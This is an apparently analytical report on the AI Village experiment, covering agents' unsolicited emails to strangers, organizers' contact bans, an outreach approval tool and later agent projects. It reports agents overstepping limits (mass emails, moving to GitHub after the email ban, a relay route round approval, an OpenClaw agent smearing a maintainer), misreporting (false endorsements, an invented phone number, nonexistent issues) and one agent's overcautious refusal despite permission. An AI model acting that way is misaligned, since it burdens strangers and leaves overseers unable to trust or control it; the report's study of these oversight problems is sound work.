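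Both emails to Schneier were about his subject and offered him something he might not have known, while the email to Pike told him about his own career. That probably explains some of the difference in how the emails were received, although Shevlin and Schneier also had a professional reason to be curious. One of Schneier's readers asked what would happen when a thousand agents chose to write to the same researchers. At that volume, even welcome emails could become a nuisance.

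### The name on the emails

Willison called sending the emails under the name "Claude Opus 4.5" a "bad design choice", because he had seen people angry at Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. In suralind's thread, one commenter thought Anthropic's terms should forbid customers from using its trademark this way. Another replied that the email did come from Claude, just not from Anthropic.

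A good argument for keeping the model's name is that it tells the recipient that a machine wrote the email and which one. The Village's agents had considered the alternative in spring 2025, when they gave themselves names such as Claude Sinclair to get more replies from venues. One of the agents that wrote to Schneier complained that websites block bots whether or not they declare themselves, which rewards concealment. Operators would make this worse if they dropped honest labels to avoid a misunderstanding.

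The organizers could have addressed Willison's objection without hiding the model. With a line such as "run by the nonprofit Sage" and a staff member's address, recipients would have known whom to complain to. Adding this would have taken almost no effort and would not have reduced what the organizers could observe. Binksmith does not mention the sender name in the reply that Willison and Hawking quote, and the agents' addresses kept the same form afterwards.

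### Anger at the AI industry

In his post, Pike accused his targets of "spending trillions" on equipment that nobody can recycle. Sage is a small charity that pays to use other companies' models. As one commenter in suralind's thread put it, Pike was upset about AI itself. The data centers would exist whether or not Opus wrote to him, so no rule on contacting people could have resolved that complaint.

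Some commenters called Pike a hypocrite because he had worked for Google for years, but that has no bearing on whether the agents should have written to him. Another commenter, minimaxir, gave a more useful reply, arguing that the debate about AI in general was distracting people from what Sage had done. Startups had been sending unsolicited emails since the 2010s, and blaming the technology excuses the sender.

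Pike's anger had a wider cause, so it is weak evidence of how much an ordinary recipient minds such an email. The complaints from van Rossum and Abramov are better evidence because they were about the emails themselves. Two or three objections still do not show what share of recipients minded, because most did not answer and nobody asked them afterwards.

### Binksmith's public reply

Binksmith answered Willison on Twitter on 26 December. He argued that real-world tasks require email accounts and called it "generally valuable and important" to observe what agents tend to do with open-ended goals. Hawking quotes that remark but was unimpressed, and thought the $1,984 raised for charity was a modest return on the cost of running the models.

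Binksmith expected the time lost to the emails to be "pretty minimal". He still told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, because Pike had such a bad experience and others reacted more negatively than expected. He admitted that the instruction should probably have come in October. Willison at first thought an instruction was a poor substitute for taking away their email accounts. He then realized that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere, so the organizers would have to tell the agents not to send email anyway.

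Binksmith accepted the need for a new rule but justified it by how strongly people had reacted. He did not concede Willison's principle that the emails were objectionable whether or not anyone complained. On Binksmith's reasoning, the agents could have continued if Pike had deleted the email without replying. The quoted passages also don't mention consent or publishing people's replies.

The organizers later moved closer to their critics' position. In February 2026 Tekofsky listed the thank-you emails among the cases where "oversight proved necessary" and wrote that the team could have foreseen them, though not how severe the problem would be. This is hard to reconcile with Binksmith's surprise in December. By June Binksmith was asking whether a message would give its recipient "substantial value", a much stricter test than whether it wastes much time.

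### How a small cost adds up

Binksmith was probably right about the time lost in Christmas week. If all 157 recorded acts were emails that each reached a different person, and each person spent two minutes reading the email and working out what it was, the total would be 314 minutes, or a little over five hours.

The total grows quickly with the number of agents. On Christmas Day, Opus sent about one email every 14 minutes. If the 27 agents of August 2026 each kept up that pace for eight hours, they would send about 930 emails a day and take up 31 hours of other people's time. That is about 154 hours over a five-day week, or nearly four full-time jobs.

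The two-minute figure is a guess. If people deleted the emails after ten seconds, the weekly total would fall to about 13 hours. Either way, each recipient sees only one email, so nobody outside the experiment can notice the total. The operator can calculate it before the agents start, and should also consider how many other groups might run the same experiment.

### The case for running the experiment

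A small burden can be justified if the experiment teaches enough. Kokotajlo made the fullest case for the Village in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), where he guessed that funders of AI safety work should give it about $4 million a year. The Village's agents have to work out for themselves what a vague goal requires, whereas the designers of most tests break a problem into manageable parts. The agents can also recruit people to help them, as they could in real life. Kokotajlo expected this setting to reveal abilities and habits that nobody had thought to test for.

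The December emails are a fair example of such a habit. Binksmith had not mentioned email in the kickoff message, and nobody had designed a test of whether an agent would try to be kind by sending bulk email.

Kokotajlo also expected the Village to go viral occasionally and teach the public about AI agents. The Pike affair brought it a large audience, but not everyone understood what had happened. Some thought Anthropic had sent the email, and one commenter in suralind's thread took it for a marketing gimmick.

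Kokotajlo also considered how the Village might do harm. He was not much worried about adding to the hype around AI, but he was "a bit worried" about helping developers improve their models faster. He also expected some people to find the agents adorable and become less wary of AI as a result. He listed no drawbacks for the people agents would contact. He suggested that agents might one day have bank accounts, and argued that they would have trouble misbehaving because the Village records everything. Willison was able to use those records to reconstruct the email to Pike only after it had arrived.

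*Open-World Evaluations*, a paper Tekofsky co-wrote, makes a more technical case for testing AI in real settings. Standard benchmarks use tasks that a computer can grade. Developers can train a model for any task precise enough to grade, so a high score may exaggerate what the model can do. Scores may also understate a model's ability, for instance when a capable agent gets stuck on a CAPTCHA. Long, messy tests in real settings can therefore give earlier warning of what agents will soon be able to do. The paper concedes that such tests are hard to repeat and cannot reliably rank models.

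Its own experiment shows that researchers can run a live test without taking up much of other people's time. The researchers had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They stopped both rehearsals before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and told Apple about the results four weeks before making them public. The reviewers handled only one submission, and reviewing apps was their job. Even so, the agent gave Apple an invented phone number, which the researchers discovered only when they read the logs.

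The paper recommends that a second AI watch the first one in real time, and cites the Village's emails as a reason. That monitor could have checked the claims about Heifer against the charity's refusal. It would have had less reason to object to the thank-you emails, which followed naturally from the agents' goal, unless someone had first told it that writing to strangers was a problem.

### Which findings needed unwitting strangers

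Most of what the organizers learned from the emails did not depend on their delivery. The autumn campaigns nearly prove this, because most of those emails went to addresses that did not exist, and the false claims in them were just as informative. In December, too, the organizers could see before anyone opened an email that the agents had chosen email as their method, preferred famous people and habitually counted sent messages. The organizers could have held the messages on their own server while Gmail reported them as sent.

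Replies are harder to do without, since Sonnet 4.5 could present Heifer's refusal as an endorsement only because Heifer had answered. But volunteers could have played the charities, with some refusing the agents and some ignoring them. Other volunteers could have asked an agent to stop, to test whether it would. Staff could have written many of these replies themselves.

A test of this kind does lose some realism, because agents that never hear from anyone unexpected may suspect that the setting is artificial and behave differently. *Open-World Evaluations* argues that this matters little in a test of ability, since an agent that completes a task has shown that it can. It matters more when researchers want to know what an agent tends to do, as they did with the kindness goal. But the problem also arose with real recipients. According to Tekofsky, the Village's agents increasingly assumed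 in late 2025 that they were in training or under evaluation, and on 31 December Gemini 3 Pro described its surroundings as "this simulation".

Volunteers could have supplied every result except a full picture of how people react when a machine thanks them without warning. Volunteers are likely to be more tolerant than Pike. But Binksmith didn't say he had set out to study this reaction, and the organizers did not follow up with the recipients who didn't respond.

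The argument for giving agents real accounts is strongest for goals that let outsiders choose whether to take part. The donors, the guests in Dolores Park and the readers of the agents' blogs had all responded to something public. Venues are an intermediate case, because they publish their addresses to attract inquiries, but only from customers who can pay. The argument does not extend to sending an unsolicited message to a programmer who had nothing to sell.

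### Worse cases in 2026

Willison later treated the thank-you emails as a mild example of a growing problem. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison called this "significantly worse" than the Village's emails because the agent had attacked someone's reputation to get its code accepted. He noted that a person could have been directing the agent. Its anonymous operator later contacted Shambaugh.

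AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* (2026) is harsher about the same case. It argues that an agent that can email real people is no longer in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes are harmless, and that calling the result a "social experiment" is no excuse. It suggests that companies might do best not to offer such agents at all. That would protect people like Shambaugh and Pike, but it would have ruled out the event in the park, whose guests came by choice.

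In May Willison wrote about a café in Stockholm. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that the startup Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of hiring and stock while people made the coffee. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the sketch back. When Mona made ordering mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY".

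Willison (2026) thought this was "a whole lot worse" than an unwanted email. Pike could delete the email he received, but the police have to process an application and a supplier has to sort out an order, which would take them far longer than the two minutes in the earlier illustration. In August Willison also reported on tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

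After the café, he advised people who run such experiments to keep a human involved in any outbound action that affects others. The Village's organizers had begun doing this for unsolicited outreach a month earlier.

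## How the organizers changed the rules on contacting people

Until late December 2025 the organizers had no general rule about contact and had only corrected particular campaigns, such as the September survey, which included false promises to participants. They then banned unsolicited email and extended the ban to GitHub within the hour. In April 2026 they gave the agents a way to ask for approval case by case.

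| Date | Rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| April to late December 2025 | No general limit on contact | – |
| 26 December 2025, 18:00 UTC | No unsolicited email | People who wrote to the agent first |
| 26 December 2025, 18:37 UTC | No pull requests or comments on GitHub | None recorded |
| 14 April 2026 | Agents can request approval for unsolicited outreach | No details from the first days |
| 16 June 2026 (published description) | Approval before contacting real people or posting on websites meant for people | Replies to people who reached out; AI agents outside the Village |

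### The ban on unsolicited email

Binksmith gave the agents the first rule in two ways. According to the reply that Willison published, the organizers changed the agents' prompt "for today's run" and also sent the instruction as a chat message. The prompt change matters more over time because an agent can lose a chat message when it rewrites its notes, but it receives the standing instructions again before every action.

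The organizers have not published the rule's exact wording. AI Digest's machine-written account of the kindness goal gives it as "no unsolicited emails to anyone who hasn't contacted you first".

That account lists the rule under 26 December but has an agent mention it under 25 December. 26 December is almost certainly right, because Binksmith told Willison that day that the agents were "switching their approach completely" in that day's run. The changelog in the Village's dataset should show which date is correct.

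At 18:37 Binksmith added that the agents should not submit pull requests or comments on GitHub either. A pull request is a proposed change to someone else's code, which the project's maintainers have to review. The agents had already begun preparing such contributions to replace the emails. The first rule covered only email and their goal was still to do as many kind acts as possible, so they were not defying Binksmith. They had also switched channels in October, after Reddit blocked them.

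The second rule also stopped work unrelated to thank-you notes, such as the bug fixes Gemini 3 Pro had set out to make on GitHub at the start of the week. A working fix is more useful to a maintainer than praise, but somebody has to read and test the code to find out whether it works, which can take a volunteer much longer than deleting an email.

In February 2026 Tekofsky described the guidance more broadly, as a prompt not to send unsolicited messages to humans. This wording covers every channel, so it avoids the gap the agents had found within minutes. It is unclear whether the organizers had rewritten the prompt by then or Tekofsky was paraphrasing it.

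### The agents' consent guide and opt-in form

Two minutes after the GitHub ban, several agents were working on a document called "Pull-Based, Consent-Centric Kindness: A Field Guide for AI Village". They used "pull-based" to mean help that people ask for, rather than help an agent pushes on them. The guide had technical appendices and a decision tree for judging whether a planned act of kindness was acceptable.

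The agents then tried to put the idea into practice. Atlas Goldberg, a Village community member who had contacted Opus about an interview, suggested a platform where people could request help. Within hours the agents had built a working web form with consent boxes, a limit on how often requests could arrive, and a safeguard against two agents changing the same file at once.

The agents emailed Binksmith a detailed request for approval at 12:59 p.m., presumably Pacific time, about an hour before they stopped for the day. They checked Gmail for an answer while they finished the form, but none came. They still wrote handover notes for Day 270, which was a Saturday.

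The form would have solved the problem of consent, since nobody would hear from an agent without asking. But the agents would still have had trouble finding people to help, because they could no longer email strangers to tell them the form existed. A form like this works best for a project that already has an audience, as the Village did.

It is hard to tell how much the guide changed the agents' later behavior. They wrote it after the organizers had told them what was wrong, and a document in a shared folder affects an agent only if the agent reads it or has noted its contents. Their request to Binksmith is better evidence that their behavior changed. The ban did not clearly cover a form that people would visit by choice, but the agents asked anyway and waited. They had in effect set up their own approval process, which failed because nobody answered in time.

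### The approval tool

A ban on writing to strangers makes goals that depend on people harder to achieve. In April 2026 the agents were raising money again, this time for Doctors Without Borders. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* reports that on 14 April, Day 378, Binksmith introduced a tool named request_approval_for_unsolicited_outreach.

A bug lost every request the agents made that day, and Tekofsky fixed it on Day 379. The agents received the tool just as their fundraising target rose. They had believed they had to beat $232, but Binksmith had just corrected the previous year's total to $1,984. Tekofsky also urged them to do more than post links and to "apply all your creativity". The tool gave the organizers more control over each message, but it also loosened the December ban, because an agent could now write to a stranger if staff agreed.

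The lost requests show that any operator of such a tool has to decide what an agent should do when it gets no reply. A bug that loses requests wastes a day's work if the agent treats silence as a refusal, and releases a day's worth of messages that nobody has read if it treats silence as consent. The organizers' published description covers approvals and denials but not requests that get no reply.

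According to Binksmith's FAQ of June 2026, an agent must submit a request specifying the recipient and the content before contacting a real person or posting on a "human-centered" website. A staff member approves or denies the request, and if it is denied, the agent receives a prompt not to go ahead. Staff approve a request only if they expect the message to provide "substantial value" to the recipient. Agents do not need approval to reply to people who contacted them first or to contact AIs outside the Village.

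Binksmith introduced the system because agents overestimated how much their outreach would benefit recipients, or didn't consider it at all. A human reviewer can correct an overestimate if they judge better than the agent. But an agent can still fill in a name and a message without thinking about the recipient. Binksmith does not mention a field where the agent must explain what the recipient would gain. Adding one would make the agent consider this before requesting approval and give the reviewer a claim to check.

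Even a harmless message can fail the value test. However, the test does not explicitly require the message to be true, and it covers only the recipient, not others whom the message might affect.

### Enforcement by instruction

The approval tool does not block Gmail, so an agent can still send a message after a denial or without submitting a request. The agent also has to recognize for itself that a planned message falls under the rule.

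As Willison recognized, the organizers have to rely partly on instructions to the agents, because an agent with a browser can sign up for webmail elsewhere. It can also use other channels, such as Telegraph and the contact forms on many organizations' websites. Blocking all of these would cut off much of the web, and with it most of the tasks the organizers want to study.

A technical block cannot replace an instruction, but the organizers could use both. They manage the agents' Google Workspace accounts, and Google lets administrators hold outgoing mail for review. They could let replies through automatically by checking whether the address had written to the agent first. This would have caught the known thank-you emails, which the agents sent from their Village accounts. An agent could still get around the hold by opening another account, but that is far more deliberate than forgetting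 to ask.

Binksmith does not explain why the organizers rely on the instruction alone. One advantage for research is that they can see whether agents follow a rule they are able to break. Checking this would require comparing the approval requests with the emails and posts in the agents' computer sessions. AI Digest's dataset contains those sessions, but no one has published a comparison.

The evidence on whether agents obeyed is mixed. AI Digest's summary of July to November 2026 mentions several denials and no case in which an agent contacted the person anyway. This is weak evidence of obedience, because a language model wrote the summary and an unapproved email might never have come up in the chat. In late August a staff member, Camila, stopped an outreach strategy that DeepSeek-V3.2 had already begun and reminded the agent that its goal was to build relationships with agents. The summary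 does not make clear whether any of this outreach had approval.

Agents responded differently to other instructions that autumn. Gemini 3.5 Flash removed merchandise mocking a named academic within hours of Binksmith telling it to. Kimi K3 gave no visible answer to repeated requests about paywalled sites. An instruction sent as a message can fail because the agent does not act on its messages.

An agent can also be too strict. In October Claude Haiku 5.5 refused to post on a site called delve.town, although an administrator told it several times to post and a moderator approved the post again. Claude Fable 5 and a human collaborator, Nervli, later found a passage in the system prompt that applied only to Claude models and explained the refusal. They reported it to the organizers' help address but had received no answer by 6 November. Claude Haiku 5.5 had followed its standing instructions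 over a specific permission, which is the safer way to resolve such a conflict but kept it from doing what staff wanted.

The Village's software sometimes pushed agents in the opposite direction. During the summer an automated system sent "repeated-idling" messages to agents that seemed to be doing nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna, which received more of them than any other agent, replied that it was applying an "intentional consent-and-scope gate". The system could not distinguish an idle agent from one that had good reason to wait, such as needing permission. By 20 August it had misfired more than 40 times, and Binksmith switched it off "for now".

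### What staff approved and refused after June

The organizers have not announced a new version of the rule since June. In late July, the copy of the FAQ on AI Village's newsletter site had the same paragraph on contacting people, word for word. Parts of that copy were out of date, so it is weak evidence by itself. But staff were still approving and denying requests in November, according to AI Digest's summary.

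Those decisions clarify what "substantial value" means better than the FAQ does. On 2 November Claude Opus 5.5 asked to email the lead author of CameraBench, a test for AI models. It had found identical results for two models in all 20 cells of one comparison, which suggested a copying error. Staff approved the email within three minutes. They also approved DeepSeek-V3.2's bug report to a service called SwarmMemo, and the report earned the agent a bounty of 1,500 credits. Each message described a specific fault that the recipient could check and would probably want to fix.

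DeepSeek-V3.2 had less success with general outreach. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, a profile of the agent, lists denied requests to contact the software projects Processing, p5.js and Hydra, and to send messages about gaming and messages in German. On 27 October an administrator refused two of its requests to write to strangers, calling the messages "unwelcome".

On 5 November, staff refused an agent's request to email an author who works on language processing for medicine. Their advice went beyond the published rule: the agent should contact researchers only about larger problems and "at a much slower rate". The agent was probably Opus 5.5, whose project was finding errors in machine-learning papers. If so, staff had approved a similar email three days earlier, and they may have refused this one as much because of the number of emails as because of its content.

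It is hard for a reviewer who sees one request at a time to judge how often an agent is contacting people. On 23 October Gemini 3.1 Pro asked to send nearly identical messages about "load-bearing masonry" to a dozen retro game developers. Staff approved each one, and the machine-written summary describes the approvals as rubber-stamping. Each message might have looked like a personal note, but a reviewer who saw all twelve would have recognized a mass mailing. The tool could show reviewers the agent's other recent requests so that they can catch this.

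Eleven days later Tekofsky told the same agent, Gemini, that its Twitter posts had become repetitive and that it seemed possibly distressed. She offered it a week off from posting and human outreach, and it agreed. Gemini spent the rest of that day publishing hundreds of chapters of a thesis. Staff can therefore also restrict one agent temporarily without changing the rule for the others.

Staff approval also does not guarantee accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 once withdrew an approved email because the text overstated a claim. The reviewer had presumably judged only the text. Checking the claim would have meant looking at the work behind it, which takes far longer than reading an email.

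The system moves some of the burden of outreach from strangers to staff. At Opus's Christmas pace, 27 agents could send 930 messages a day. If they requested that many and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the reviews would take more than 15 hours a day. Staff would have to refuse most requests unread, approve them carelessly, or tell the agents to ask less often, as they did on 5 November.

### The June rule applied to five cases

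The email to Rob Pike would have needed approval, because Opus was writing to a real person who had not contacted it. It should also have failed the value test, because it told Pike about his own career and gave him no information or help he could use. Opus had no evidence that Pike would enjoy praise, though the warm reply from Caning Canada shows that some people do. Even if a reviewer thought praise had value in itself, the test requires substantial value. The tool would also have made the campaign visible, since Opus would have had to file 17 requests on Christmas Day alone if all its acts that day were emails to strangers.

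The procedure is just as clear for a pitch to a charity, but the outcome depends on the facts. In October 2025 the agents offered their benefits screener to organizations that help poor people. An accurate tool could save such an organization work, and a reviewer who knew little about the field might approve the offer. The false claim that Heifer had adopted the screener would have made approval more likely, because a tool looks more valuable if a large charity uses it. A reviewer would have to ask for Heifer's reply to discover that the claim was false. The test also leaves out Heifer, which did not receive these emails but whose name the agents were misusing.

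The test is even harder to apply to appeals for donations. If an agent asks someone to give to Doctors Without Borders, the main benefit goes to patients, while the donor gives up money. A literal reading of the test would exclude nearly all such appeals. Staff could reasonably count the chance to support a good cause as a benefit to the donor, but that reading could also justify many unwanted emails.

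By April 2026 the agents had organized a cleanup of Devoe Park, the kind of project that involves corresponding with officials, such as those at a city parks office. If an official writes first, an agent may answer without asking for approval. The FAQ is ambiguous about whether an agent that wrote first needs approval to continue the exchange, because the official has replied but did not reach out. The practical reading is that approval of the first email covers the ordinary exchange that follows, since staff would otherwise have to approve every confirmation of a date.

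Under that reading, a later email in the exchange needs no approval, even though it can contain a false statement or impose more on the office than the first one did, for example by asking for equipment or promising a number of volunteers. The exemption also doesn't clearly stop an agent from answering someone who wants no further contact. Van Rossum wrote "Stop" to an agent, so on a generous reading the agent could have sent its apology without approval. An operator could prevent most of these problems by requiring approval for new requests within an exchange and treating any request to stop as final.

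A post on a forum for people clearly needs approval. On 7 April 2026, a week before the tool arrived, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that the fundraiser had collected $115 from three supporters, and linked to a page tracking the total. The post was in an open thread, where readers expect miscellaneous news, and the account's name identified it as a bot. Readers could skip the post in a second, so it was less of an imposition than an email.

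The value test is hard to apply to such a post because the agent has to name a recipient, but a forum has thousands of readers, most of whom gain nothing from any particular comment. Staff could instead ask whether the forum welcomes posts by AI agents and whether this one adds to the discussion. The FAQ does not mention a website's own rules, which matter because moderators have to deal with posts that break them. Tekofsky reports that the same agent also tried to post on Hacker News and the discussion site LessWrong. The refusal of GPT-5.2's post to YouTube Help in November is easier to explain, because a request for technical support mainly benefits the agent, while the people who answer it do the work.

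Both the June rule and its exemption could apply to the last case, an issue like those the agents opened on outside agents' projects in March 2026. The agents need approval to contact a person but not to contact an AI, and both the outside agent and the person who maintains the code may read the issue. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) describes one outside agent, a Claude model, that had a human companion. The two took part in a discussion with the Village's agents on GitHub.

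That month Claude Opus 4.6 found 50 agents listed in a public registry and wrote to them through A2A, a protocol that lets agents exchange messages directly. These messages fit the exemption much better than a GitHub issue does, because a program receives and answers them and no person has to read them, although somebody may pay for the computing.

It is also unclear whether the GitHub ban still applied to the agents when they opened the issues. AI Digest summarized the ban as covering pull requests and comments, and an issue is strictly neither. Tekofsky's kickoff message encouraged the agents to find ways of reaching other agents and did not mention human maintainers. By the autumn, DeepSeek-V3.2 was asking for approval before approaching software projects, even though its goal was to build relationships with agents. Staff refused several of these requests, and they evidently regarded contacting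 an ordinary software project as contacting people. For a project that an agent and a person run together, the safest approach is to require approval whenever a person will be notified.

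## What the agents achieved under the new rules in 2026

After restricting contact with strangers, the organizers kept setting goals that depended on people outside the Village. Two goals in the table, the fundraiser and the event, closely resemble ones from 2025.

| Goal | Dates in 2026 | Contact rule | Main channels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up a park | 9–13 February | No unsolicited messages to people | Articles, GitHub, a volunteer's Tumblr posts | 13 sign-ups |
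| Interact with outside AI agents | 23–27 March | Same ban, which did not cover AI agents | Direct messages between agents, GitHub, agent platforms | Exchanges with more than 15 agents |
| Raise money for Doctors Without Borders | April | Same ban until 14 April, then approval case by case | Campaign website, agent platforms, a forum, YouTube | $510 from 17 donors |
| Organize an event in San Francisco | 8–13 June | Approval case by case | RSVP page, the organizers' newsletter, a human organizer | 15 guests |

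### The park cleanup

The agents chose two parks using complaints residents had made to their cities' 311 lines. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* gives 260 litter complaints for Devoe Park in the Bronx and 23 trash reports in 30 days for Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco. The Bronx figure probably overstates the park's problem, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had reported it as the total for the whole zip code.

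The agents first submitted formal requests for human helpers at both parks, but nobody answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept posting links to a sign-up form that did not work, and the agents could not work out which of them owned the form or how to read the responses. Some of the Twitter accounts they planned to use for publicity did not exist.

What the agents published attracted volunteers. Alice, who used the name bearsharktopus-dev, offered to spread the word on Tumblr and put together a group of her own. Another volunteer said an article about why parks stay dirty had caught their attention. By the last day, ten people had signed up for Devoe Park and three for Mission Dolores, and they were agreeing on a meeting time among themselves in a public GitHub thread.

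AI Digest concludes that people respond better when they choose to take part than when agents formally ask them. That fits what happened in 2025, but this week adds little evidence for it, because the agents' unanswered requests may have gone to a channel that nobody was reading.

On 12 February, two days before the cleanup, Gemini 3 Pro noticed that all the agents' documents gave the wrong address for Devoe Park. Volunteers who followed them would have ended up at another park three miles away. The agents corrected dozens of files, and the next day they fixed a calendar file with the wrong date. The contact rule did not protect against these mistakes, since the people at risk had all volunteered. A reviewer reading an invitation would probably have missed the wrong address too, unless they looked it up.

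San Francisco's parks department told the agents that it needed three to four weeks' notice, so they postponed the Mission Dolores cleanup, which left its three volunteers without an event. Someone had presumably written to the department first, but it is unclear who, or whether the Village's staff had agreed. The message may have broken the December ban, which had no exception for public offices, though the burden was small because a parks department expects inquiries about events.

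The turnout at Devoe Park has not been published, because AI Digest's account ends on the Friday before the event. That week in Philadelphia, Alice did the first cleanup that was documented with photographs. She did it on her own initiative after reading the agents' articles.

Under the ban, the agents still worked with outsiders who were interested in them. *A call for experiments in LLM villages* (Carrigan, 2026) reprints a post that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on 18 February after Mark Carrigan, an academic at the University of Manchester, suggested the subject. The exchange felt to Carrigan like the beginning of a research collaboration. In the post, Opus advises anyone starting a similar experiment to give agents explicit limits, because "No unsolicited outreach" is clearer than "be respectful".

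This opinion comes from a model that had to follow the rule, but there is a good argument for it. An agent can check its inbox to see whether somebody wrote first, whereas in December the agents had judged poorly what people would welcome. The approval system introduced in April returned to a vaguer standard, "substantial value", but made staff responsible for applying it.

### Contact with agents outside the Village

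The ban covered only messages to people, so the agents could write freely to other AI systems when Tekofsky set that as their goal on 23 March. Claude Opus 4.6 got its first replies from agents listed in a public registry. One came from Mycelnet, a network of at least 14 agents. Another agent, Kai, acknowledged the message and said it would answer when it "wakes up".

By the end of the week, the Village's agents had held live exchanges with more than 15 other agents, according to AI Digest. They had found at least 96 in registries, but only about 30% of them had a working address. The rest returned errors or required payment.

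The agents' count of their contacts on GitHub is less reliable. They said they had opened more than 20 issues on outside projects in the first half hour, then discovered that some of those issues did not exist. They had to check which of more than 30 claimed attempts were real, and AI Digest gives no corrected total. An operator who relied on the agents' reports would have overestimated how many maintainers they had disturbed. If an agent forgot what it had sent, an operator could instead underestimate the number.

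Some of the exchanges were useful to both sides. An agent from Mycelnet studied the Village's records and found that its agents sent about twice as many messages in the first half hour of a session as later on. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 11 days of chat and found a ratio of 2.88. CogniRelay, an outside project that helps agents keep information between sessions, wanted a test subject and accepted Claude Opus 4.5. With CogniRelay's notes, Opus took its first productive action after 22 seconds instead of 68, though a test on one agent is weak evidence that the method works.

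On the last day, the agents tried to comment on an AI identity framework from NIST, the US agency for technical standards. Email quarantine and website errors blocked their attempts. Hermes, an outside Claude agent, and its human companion, Carla, then helped to submit the comment for them.

This probably did no harm, since government agencies routinely invite comments from the public. But it shows a way around the later approval rule. A Village agent can write to an outside AI without permission, and that AI or its owner might then pass the message to a person. The published rule does not mention messages relayed this way.

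### The 2026 fundraiser

In April some of the agents marked the Village's first anniversary by raising $510 from 17 donors for Doctors Without Borders. The 2025 fundraiser had brought in $1,984, nearly four times as much.

Although the ban on unsolicited messages was in force from the start, the agents still posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) introduced itself as an AI agent, linked to the donation page and told readers that every dollar would go to the charity. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed with two progress reports. Someone replied in *Open thread* (2026), where the comments appeared, and asked the agents to read the forum's norms, because the comments were promotional and so might be spam, and because nobody had explained what Doctors Without Borders had to do with effective altruism. The wording suggests the reply came from the forum's staff. Readers voted down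 both of Gemini's comments, apparently to about −8 and −4.

The posts did little for the campaign. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) reported that the campaign had $65 from two donors on 3 April and only one more donor four days later. Even if all three came from the forum, the agents had gained only three donors and had annoyed some of the people most likely to be curious about them. It is uncertain whether the posts broke the December ban, because the agents had not written to anyone in particular, but nobody on the forum had asked for an appeal.

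The campaign had raised $300 when the approval tool arrived on 14 April, and the agents raised another $210 before the campaign closed. Staff could now permit messages that the ban would have ruled out, but approvals were slow, according to AI Digest, which gives no waiting times. The experiment ran for only four hours a day, so an agent that waited until the next session for an answer would lose a fifth of its working week.

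Meanwhile, the agents made a 29-page campaign site, two videos, a trivia game about the charity, a memory game about medical supplies and a poem that was to appear once donations reached $500. None of this needed approval. The most useful outside help came from a supporter called Minuteandone. GPT-5.4 had assumed it could not open a YouTube channel, and Minuteandone told it that it could. Minuteandone also found broken links in the video descriptions and suggested making a game.

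Minuteandone, a supporter, objected to the agents' page that generated thank-you letters for donors. Minuteandone wrote that it felt "kinda like your lying" because the letters were not personal and did not come from the agents. The agents fixed the page, along with the other problems Minuteandone raised. Critics of the December emails had made a similar complaint about thanks that nobody meant, but this time it came from someone the agents were already talking to, and they could act on it within minutes.

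### Why the agents raised less than in 2025

Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to the loss of the audience that gave most of the 2025 donations. Fewer people followed closely in 2026, partly because viewers could no longer write in the group chat, so they could not help the agents, tease them or become attached to them. AI agents had also become an ordinary part of many people's work, which made a fundraiser run by agents less novel.

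The agents also had fewer followers than in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds on Twitter that year, while GPT-5.4 had barely ten. The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which rarely have money to give. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Tekofsky thinks the agents were carrying on from their week of contact with outside agents. The ban may also have encouraged this, since it still let agents contact other AIs without limit.

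Tekofsky does not list the contact rules among the causes. Kozobarich mentions that the agents had rules against writing to strangers and were hesitant about opening social media accounts, but also found that they misjudged what was holding donations back. The agents worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI, so they put more work into public receipts and ways to verify the donation link than into finding donors.

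The rules probably explain only a small part of the drop. Emails to strangers had contributed little in 2025, so forbidding them probably did not hurt the campaign much. However, the 2026 agents were better at using email, so they might have achieved more with it than the 2025 agents did.

Between the two campaigns, the organizers closed the chat, restricted outreach and replaced the models, while the public grew used to agents. The agents also chose a different charity. Any of these changes could account for some of the $1,474 drop, and one campaign in each year is too few to separate their effects. Comparing the weeks before and after 14 April does not separate them either, because the excitement of the anniversary was fading and two new agents joined during the second half.

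The organizers could have isolated the effect of the rule by running two teams at once, with the same models and charity, and answering one team's requests within minutes while refusing all of the other's. They would have needed many more than 17 donors to tell a real difference from chance. They could have tested Tekofsky's explanation in the same way, by restoring the viewers' chat for one team.

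### An event with a human organizer

In 2025 the agents had spent weeks looking for a venue, though they could not afford one. On 8 June 2026 the organizers gave four agents a similar goal, money and an experienced helper, Larissa Schiavo, who had hosted the reading in Dolores Park. Schiavo offered the agents two venues (AI Digest, 2026). They chose the smaller, The Fold, which holds about 150 people, and she signed the rental agreement. The organizers had paid for the venue by the middle of the first afternoon.

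This removed the main reason for writing to strangers. The agents no longer had to ask venues for prices, so they could concentrate on the program, the signs and the games. Claude Opus 4.8 also noticed an error in the street address before it reached the flyers. The agents planning the park cleanup had not noticed a similar error until the fourth day.

Schiavo did the physical work. She bought supplies, had the signs printed at FedEx when her printer broke, and tested the microphones, projector and Wi-Fi at the venue. Two of her friends came to help with the demonstrations. The project still depended heavily on other people's time, but they had agreed to help and could talk to the agents in the chat.

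Guests signed up on Partiful, an invitation service. After the organizers' newsletter mentioned the event, 37 people had said they were coming, and the number later passed 70. Fifteen came, about a fifth of those who signed up. The 2025 reading had drawn about 23, many of them Schiavo's acquaintances, so neither figure is a good measure of how many people the agents could attract on their own.

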